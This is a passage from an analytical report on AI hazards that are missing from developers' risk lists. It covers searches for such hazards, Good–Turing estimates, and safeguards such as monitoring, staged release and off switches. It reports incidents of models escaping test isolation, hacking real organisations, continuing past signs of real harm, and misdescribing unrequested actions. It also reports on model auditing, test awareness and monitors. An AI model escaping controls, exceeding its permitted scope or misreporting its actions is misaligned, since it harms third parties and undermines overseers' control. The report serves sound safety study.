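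Gary Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company and the employees are anonymous, but the newspaper says it saw the messages. If the account is accurate, the executives were less careful because they were in a hurry. That would be a different problem from misreading a clean result.

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, blames regulation tied to release dates. She points out that governments want companies to test a model before releasing it, but the company may already be using it extensively by then. She suggests running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. This would check internal models for the hazards already on the list, but not for any others. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so more frequent testing would also create more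 opportunities for such an attack unless companies made the tests safer.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

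Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

The incidents differed in what Claude did when it saw signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

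The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either.

Spot checks would probably not have helped much. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Even Anthropic's full automated search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company disclosed in a later assessment. It found the incident in August, while assembling records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

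Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In the later assessment, it concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. To test this, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

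The new interpretation affects which kind of gap this was. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattack, so if the incidents were ordinary cyberattacks caused by a badly configured test, the company had left a known hazard off its list. If the main problem was Claude's recklessness, the incidents arguably belong under the broad heading "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and Anthropic had failed to look for a listed hazard in its own tests.

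A hazard left off the list can still be tested. Anthropic had been testing Claude's cyber skills since February 2025, even though it had no threshold for them. But those tests measured how well Claude could attack, while the harm depended on whether Claude would stop.

### Has a hazard that nobody had thought of caused harm yet?

None of these cases clearly involved a new kind of hazard. The closest may be the incidents in Anthropic's later assessment, where the company admits that its testing before release "did not anticipate" them. It had never given Claude a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Although that situation was new, Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour and does not think it found a new kind of misalignment.

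The way OpenAI's agents worked together is another possible example. Agents with separate tasks shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes adopted one another's goals. Hammond and colleagues had raised the possibility of such group behaviour in 2025, but it still surprised many people.

These three cases don't show that unforeseen hazards are rare. Even if they were a random sample, finding no unforeseen hazards among them would be compatible with such hazards causing up to 63% of all such harms, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, since they came to light partly because people knew what to look for. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access because OpenAI's models had just reached the internet without permission. Even a thorough search of that kind could have missed a harm unrelated to the internet.

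Almost any hazard can also look familiar if someone describes it broadly enough. "A computer system does something harmful that its owner did not intend" would cover all three cases, and engineers have long worried about that. A fairer standard is whether anyone had described the danger precisely enough for the developer to prepare for it. OpenAI's warning about sandboxing meets that standard. Its general discussions of sycophancy probably do too, since the company was able to add tests soon after the withdrawal.

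### A new kind of risk or ordinary negligence?

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the attack on his company the first by an autonomous agent and "an unprecedented event". Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue wants OpenAI to publish full records of what its models did and provide $100 million of computing power for new defences. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects that future incidents may look different. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the incident, said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

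Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing the incident as AI going rogue. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and has audited safety in the nuclear industry. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that OpenAI trained agents to attack computer systems and to work together, gave them an impossible task in an insecure environment, and then did not monitor them. She thinks talk of rogue AI makes the models look powerful and relieves the company of responsibility.

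Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by TechCrunch, summarises similar criticisms that several security practitioners made soon after the attack. The researcher Martin Boone thought an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called the incident a huge failure of control. Dan Guido, who founded the security firm Trail of Bits, stressed that the isolation had failed while the safety protections were switched off. The article acknowledges that it is easier to criticise after the event, and OpenAI says it had tested the environment beforehand.

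The underlying danger was also old. In Scientific American, Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, attributes the attack to misspecified goals, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its designers want. In its own account, OpenAI cites a well-known example from about ten years earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

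The two readings are more compatible than they seem. An event can be both unprecedented and expected for years, as Toner says this one was. Poor isolation and bad behaviour by the models can also both be necessary causes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also thinks Claude should behave properly when other protections fail.

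Khlaaf also says METR should have said its evidence was too limited to support a clear conclusion, because it saw the agents' written reasoning and messages but not the system logs. Anthropic's experience partly supports her caution, since the company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. But when Anthropic examined its incidents more closely, it put more of the blame on the model's behaviour, so negligence explains less of what happened than she suggests.

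If the attack revealed a new kind of risk, it supports the claim that the lists are incomplete, and developers should spend more on finding unknown hazards and on safeguards that don't depend on predicting them. But anyone who argues this must say what was new. OpenAI's list included cyberattacks, and its legal framework also listed models that evade their developer's controls. Perhaps the newest element was that no person had chosen to attack Hugging Face. That might justify a separate threat model for a company's own agents, but it doesn't show that the lists missed an entire category of risk.

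If the cause was negligence, a longer list would have made little difference, because OpenAI had already named the hazard but had not acted on it everywhere. The incident would then be poor evidence for critics' claim that unlisted hazards are the main problem. It also counts against the argument that a company with fewer hazards to worry about can protect people better against each one, because OpenAI had only three Tracked Categories and a hazard in one of them still led to an attack on another company. A single failure doesn't refute that argument, but it shows that a short list is not enough to ensure good protection.

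*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that blames OpenAI for its agents' conduct, a claim the company says has no merit. If negligence was the cause, outsiders also need to check how AI companies work, as well as what their models can do. Khlaaf wants governments to require independent audits that examine both. An auditor who looked only at test scores in July 2026 might have learned that OpenAI's models were very good at cyberattacks, but not that the company had left the tests unmonitored.

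## Can unlisted hazards be found, or their risk estimated?

Developers can find some unlisted hazards by searching for them, and can roughly estimate how often new kinds of problems will still appear. Nobody has a good way to estimate how severe the undiscovered problems are.

Carmakers have a standard for this kind of search, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, an automatic brake might work as designed and still stop the car because of a shadow on the road. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can change the design to address known hazardous scenarios, but they first have to find the unknown ones by driving and simulating in varied conditions. They try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is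 acceptable, even though some of those scenarios may remain.

A scenario is narrower than a hazard. Every carmaker knows that a car can run somebody over, but this can happen in ways that no engineer has imagined. A search may therefore find an unlisted hazard or a new route to a listed one.

Capability thresholds cover only the known part of the risk. AI developers have four main ways to search the rest:

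| Way of searching | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended expert testing | Skilled people's time, access to the model | Findings and impressions | Whatever the testers don't think to try |
| Automated auditing | Scenarios that people wrote, other AI models | Scored conversations | Scenarios nobody wrote, harms the scoring model doesn't recognise |
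| Analysis of real use | Records of users' conversations | Patterns of use, rates of misbehaviour | Rare events, uses missing from the records |
| Incident reports | Accounts from people who caused, suffered or noticed harm | Cases to investigate | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

### Expert testers

In open-ended testing, experts examine a model without a fixed target and follow up on whatever looks odd. Researchers found emergent misalignment in roughly this way. But experts often report an impression rather than a measurement, and a company may not act on it, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

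One way to measure how well experts search is to hide something for them to find. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not find it. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that outside testers may miss a lot if a developer lets them only chat with the model.

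Planted flaws can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws (75%) and six flaws that nobody planted, the model probably had about eight real flaws (6 ÷ 0.75), so about two remain undiscovered. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier to find, because people can only plant flaws they have already thought of, so the number still undiscovered is likely to be higher.

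*AuditBench* (2026) uses planted behaviours to compare auditing techniques by whether their output would help an investigator who had no idea what to look for. This is a good standard for judging a search for unlisted hazards, because a technique that only confirms suspicions is little help to an investigator who doesn't yet suspect anything.

### Models that audit other models

Experts can read only a limited number of conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that automates much of the work. A researcher writes a short scenario description, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the documents and software that the scenario needs, and tries to draw out the behaviour being tested. If one approach fails, it can go back and try another. A "judge" model scores the conversation on 36 scales, including a catch-all scale for anything that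 might be concerning, and researchers read the conversations that look most interesting.

In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Without being asked, some models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers. The researchers read the conversations, identified four factors that might explain this, and tested each one. In one test they made the supposed wrongdoing harmless, for example by having a company dump clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes tried to report it, although less often, so they may have been responding partly to how the story was set up.

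Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181 and produced 362 conversations with each model. xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took unrequested actions and then misdescribed them when questioned. The judge already had scales for unrequested action and for deceiving users, and researchers noticed that the two occurred together when they read the conversations. The tool had narrowed the search, but people still had to recognise the pattern.

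People also have to supply the ideas for an automated audit's scenarios. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, but good at varying one that a person had written. Newer models may be better at inventing them. If they aren't, an automated audit mostly explores dangers similar to those somebody has already imagined. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results can also depend on what background material the auditor receives.

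Another weakness is that the scenarios often look artificial. Anthropic found that the auditor, when simulating users, used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared audits with real coding sessions. The audit seemed more realistic than the real session only 4.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would do so about half the time. When the auditor had real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so the artificial setting had not obviously distorted the result in this case.

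Making a test more realistic can also improve a model's score because the model overlooks the opportunity to misbehave. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models overlooked them.

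Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool is independent of any AI developer. The third version has an add-on that runs tests inside the software a model would use in practice. It also connects to another tool, Bloom, so researchers can find an odd behaviour with Petri and then study it in depth with Bloom.

Petri's scores are not estimates of risk. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that the absolute scores vary with the mix of scenarios, although comparisons between models are still informative. For example, a developer could halve a model's deception score by doubling the number of scenarios and giving the model no reason to deceive anyone in the new ones.

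### Analysis of real use

Users try things that testers don't think of. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that looks for patterns in conversations with Claude while keeping the conversations private. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation obviously broke the rules, so a test that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the abuse. But Clio discards very small groups to protect privacy, so one person doing something new and dangerous might not show up.

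Clio studies a model that people are already using. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to get similar information before release. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last answer and everything after it, and have the new model answer instead. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other models then estimate how common each kind is, and the researchers check these estimates against real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

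The unforeseen problem in this period was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during those releases. When they later applied their method to GPT-5.1, they found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common problem, which the researchers already knew about.

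The frequency of a known problem can still be hard to predict. Williams and colleagues forecast that calculator hacking would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their other forecasts were much closer, and they attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Overall, their method was no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. It had smaller errors than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency changed by at least half. The assumption also can't be applied to a new kind of misbehaviour, because no previous rate is known.

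Simulated conversations are much harder for a model to recognise as tests than those from ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each ordinary test as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The main weakness of sampling old conversations is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Old conversations also contain few requests that depend on abilities only the new model has. The main study excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding product and software that outside companies had built on its models, where a model may have more power to act.

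### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal events too rare to show up in any practical test. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was an unknown scenario involving a familiar hazard.

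The case also shows how much incident reporting depends on whoever files the report. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. AI developers have the same incentive to leave things out, and victims may not know that anything happened, as with Claude's intrusions.

One company's report can help others find problems of their own, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum lists voluntary disclosure between developers as one way its members share information. However, reports are a poor way to find slow or widely spread harms, because there may be no single event to report. Reports also come too late for any hazard whose first instance is a catastrophe.

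### Tracking surprises

None of these searches can prove that nothing is left to find, but researchers can use their records to estimate how often new problems still appear. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving cars, has proposed tracking how often a vehicle encounters surprises, meaning events that its safety analysis did not cover. If surprises remain as frequent after engineers have fixed the problems that earlier ones revealed, many more probably remain.

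An AI developer could estimate the risk from unlisted hazards by counting how many incidents per million conversations fit none of its threat models. It would need to decide beforehand what counts as fitting a threat model, because almost any incident can seem predictable afterwards.

Counting surprises is not enough to predict how much fixing them will help. One car might have 10 kinds of flaw, each appearing once in 1,000 miles, and another might have 10,000 kinds, each appearing once in a million miles. Both cars would have a surprise about every 100 miles. Fixing ten kinds of flaw would remove all of the first car's surprises but only a thousandth of the second car's.

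After 10,000 miles, each car would have had about 100 surprises. The first car's engineers would have seen each kind of surprise about ten times, while the second car's would have seen nearly every kind only once. Seeing many kinds only once is therefore a sign that many others remain unseen.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

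chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all observations

The estimate works by treating each observation in the records as if it had come last. It would then have been new only if no other observation was of the same kind, so the share of observations that would have been new is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

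Suppose a developer does 2,000 audit runs and assigns each one a single kind of outcome. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that another run would produce a new kind is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. If real use resembled the audit, about 6,000 in a million conversations would have outcomes of a kind that the audit never produced, though many of those outcomes might be harmless. To estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, the developer would count only the kinds of failure seen once and still divide by all 2,000 runs.

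The estimate gives the chance of meeting something new, not the number of new things that exist. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, 14,376 of which appear only once, so the formula gives about a 1.6% chance that the next word of a newly found work would be one he had not used elsewhere. Yet *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts an analysis that put the number of words he knew but never used at 35,000 or more. A model could likewise have thousands of undiscovered kinds of failure even if a user rarely met any of them.

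Marcel Böhme applied the method to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He treated a program's behaviours as species and the tests as a biologist's samples. If a testing program has run for days and almost every behaviour it has found has appeared many times, the next test is unlikely to reveal a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning and also counts situations that appeared too rarely in the data for anyone to rely on the system when they occur.

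### When to stop testing

A developer that checks the estimate after every run and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

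1 + λ(u − x)

Here x is 1 if the run produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u at 10% and λ at 0.5, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.55. The gambler needs 13 good runs to win back the loss from one bad run.

As long as the true chance of a new kind of failure is 10% or more, the bet is fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance has fallen below 10%. With these settings, reaching $20 would take 62 runs if none of them produced a new kind of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that several discoveries early in testing set the gambler back less.

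Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in another session was below 10%, which is a weak guarantee for so much testing. If an AI judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions on average, but the developer had to run 8,943.

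### What the estimates leave out

The estimated chance of a new kind of failure depends on how testers define a kind. It never falls if they treat every failure as unique, and it drops to zero after the second failure if they put all failures in one category. A company could therefore lower its estimate by merging categories, and an outsider would need to see the categories to notice.

The formula also ignores severity, which is a more serious limit. The 12 kinds of failure seen once in the example could all be formatting errors. If the model also had a catastrophic failure that occurred once in 10 million runs, the estimate would almost certainly still be 0.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the remaining failures are mild, so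 the formula is more useful when it gives a high estimate and shows that the search is unfinished.

The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference if they know exactly what it is, but nobody knows this for a product with new abilities. Attackers also break the assumption by searching for a rare input that makes a model fail and then using it repeatedly, so a failure that is one in a million among ordinary users could become common.

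Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, though this may not always make them look better. Some Claude models misbehaved more when researchers made tests harder to recognise, while some other models' behaviour was less concerning when they were less aware of the test.

Finally, someone or something has to recognise the harm. If a developer's grader finds no harm in 3,000 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harm would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this holds only for harms that the grader would recognise. If it misses half of the harmful runs, the limit doubles to about 0.2%. The runs provide no limit on the rate of any kind of harm that the grader never recognises.

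AI graders miss more when they aren't told what to look for. For *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) created examples of ten kinds of covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising and invented consensus. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of them when given a description of the particular kind, 33% when given all ten descriptions at once, and 52% when asked only about manipulation in general. These were fairly easy cases, since each manipulation was obvious and appeared in a single answer.

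A grader that misses few manipulative answers can wrongly flag many harmless ones. Without a specific description, Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the manipulative answers but flagged 66% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10%. If 100 of 100,000 answers were manipulative, GPT-5.4 would catch 73 and wrongly flag 9,990. A reviewer would have to read about 138 flagged answers to find one real case, and might well stop before reaching it.

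## Which safeguards work without knowing the hazard in advance?

A circuit breaker cuts the power whether the fault is in the toaster, the kettle or the wall. It is a hazard-independent safeguard, which means it can limit harm even if nobody predicted the particular hazard. It still depends on the assumption that the hazard will cause too much current, so it does nothing if a toaster working normally sets fire to a curtain.

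The main safeguards of this kind for AI also make assumptions:

| Safeguard | How it can limit an unforeseen harm | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Leaves spare room, in ability, access or time | The danger grows in the direction where there is room |
| Independent layers of protection | One layer holds when another fails | No single cause defeats them all |
| Staged release, with the means to withdraw | The harm reaches few people before the developer stops it | Someone notices in time, and the developer still controls the model |
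| Review after a jump in general ability or computing power | Experts look again when many abilities may have changed | The measure registers the jump, and the reviewers find the danger |

### Portable pumps after Fukushima

The best model comes from nuclear power. Safety rules had mostly started from the possible causes of an accident, and the tsunami at Fukushima cut the power for longer than the Japanese rules had allowed for. In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plant operators to start from the consequence instead. Each had to assume that its plant had lost all alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water, for whatever reason, and show that it could still keep the fuel cool.

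The industry's answer is a programme called FLEX. For the first few hours, the staff rely on batteries and pumps already installed in the plant. Then they connect portable generators and pumps kept on site. The portable pumps move water equally well after a flood, a storm or an act of sabotage. More equipment comes from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver it within 24 hours.

But the pump has to survive the event that cut the power. After Fukushima, new studies found that some plants could face larger floods and earthquakes than their designers had assumed. In January 2019, the NRC's commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the portable equipment from these larger events, and left the question to reviews of individual plants. Critics, including the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the equipment might fail in the emergencies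 it was meant for. So even this safeguard requires someone to estimate particular hazards to decide where to store the pumps.

American operators estimated that their post-Fukushima measures cost about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million for each of about 100 reactors. The NRC normally has to show that a new requirement is worth its cost, which is difficult when nobody knows how likely the accident is. It avoided this by declaring the equipment necessary for "adequate protection", a legal ground that doesn't require weighing costs.

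An AI developer could similarly ask how it would notice and stop a model that had already escaped from its test environment. The developer could answer this without a list of escape routes.

### Margins of ability and of time

A safety margin helps only if it is measured from the right point. The wide margin in the dose of the drug TGN1412 was not, and a margin below a biological-risk threshold for AI has the same weakness.

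A waiting period is a more general kind of margin. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted an experimental rule that it must wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's abilities. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its successor without human involvement.

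Waiting helps only if people examine the model in the meantime and the danger appears before they finish. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a certain flaw and have the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it within 14 days about 37% of the time, within 60 days about 86%, and within 90 days about 95%. If the flaw appears only in response to an unusual cue, as with the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, even 90 days may not be long enough.

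### Three layers and one common cause

Suppose a developer has three independent layers of protection, and each fails 10% of the time. All three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of one cause defeating all three. The chance that everything fails becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

That is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. Adding layers hardly helps:

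| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

Halving the common cause to 1% would bring the three-layer figure down to 1.1%, a much bigger improvement than a fourth layer.

Testers who examined each layer separately could easily miss the common cause, because each layer would fail about 12% of the time instead of 10%. Attacking all three layers together would work better. In 100 such trials, testers would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one complete failure if the true rate was 2.1%, and about a 10% chance if the layers were independent. This works only if the trials include the situations that trigger the common cause, which is hard to ensure when nobody has thought of that cause.

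OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as intended) and security measures that limit what a model can reach. Several things could defeat more than one of these safeguards, even though they seem fairly independent. A model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, may also be skilled enough to mislead a monitor. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and two models with similar training could share a blind spot. People can also weaken several safeguards for the same test, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

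Layered safeguards helped on September 20, 2026, when a model in training used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get past OpenAI's network isolation. An agent reached a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

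This is good evidence that a second layer can catch what the first one misses. It is weaker evidence about unlisted hazards, because after July OpenAI was looking for this kind of escape. Its automated investigators check for a broad but predefined set of hazards: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A monitor checking for those four things would probably not have stopped the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

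### Staged release and the means to stop

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and the developer notices the problem after about ten cases. If the developer starts with 1,000 users and adds ten times as many at each stage, it will probably stop during the third stage, when 111,000 people have used the model and about 11 have been harmed. Releasing the update to everyone at once would harm 50,000.

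The method fails for harms that appear slowly. With two weeks between stages, the same developer would go from 1,000 users to 500 million in 12 weeks. If the harm took six months to emerge, all 500 million users would have the model before the first case appeared.

The developer also needs to be able to withdraw the model. It can't do this with a stolen copy or an open-weight model that people have downloaded. For its own research systems, OpenAI has built a central control system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system itself goes down, the models' output also stops. This fail-safe design works without anyone predicting what might go wrong. IT之家 adds that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

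The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore have about an hour to act after the first flag, and much longer if the system detects nothing.

If the staff can't conclusively show within the second of those half hours that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to identify the hazard or describe how it could lead to catastrophe first. The rule applies only to alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, so it would not help a tester who thought a model "felt" slightly off.

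### Reviews after a jump in ability

A model's abilities tend to rise together, so a large gain in general ability is a reason to look for new dangers even if the model hasn't crossed the threshold for any listed hazard. The difficulty is choosing how to measure general ability.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, the company's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards for the industry. Under the proposal, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each of a series of general ability levels. One of the main measures would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that come next in a test passage, then:

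perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The measure isn't specific to biology or hacking, so a company can use it without a list of hazards.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and the proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the limits. The missed gains matter most for unlisted hazards, since a company could make a model much more capable using these techniques without triggering a review.

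For the first level, OpenAI suggests that companies should mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is a sensible first requirement when the hazard is unknown, since people who can't see what a model is doing are unlikely to notice a new kind of harm.

Computing power is easier to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but a fixed limit becomes outdated as methods improve. If each unit of computing power becomes three times as effective every year, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline year, then after two years a new model could be as capable as an earlier one trained at the limit while using a ninth of the computing power.

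"Effective compute" corrects for this by counting better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic's earlier policies called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise. In its baseline year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. At twice that pace, it would take less than four months. This trigger would have made reviews more frequent as progress sped up, but Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

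### What a safety case can record

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram, with the overall claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results or other evidence at the bottom.

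A structured safety argument makes it harder to pass over a hazard that nobody tested for. Suppose the top claim is that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and the claims below it concern biological weapons, cyberattack and mass persuasion. If the developer has tested only for the first two, the claim about persuasion has no evidence to support it. In the most common notation, engineers mark such a claim with a small diamond to show that the argument is unfinished. The person who approves the release then has to accept the gap openly or send the work back, whereas a report that the model crossed no threshold could leave persuasion out.

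Feakins and colleagues, at a centre for safe AI in York, describe two other records that serve this purpose. A hazard log lists each known hazard and can link it to the actions meant to reduce it. A record of residual risk shows the risk that remains after those actions, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

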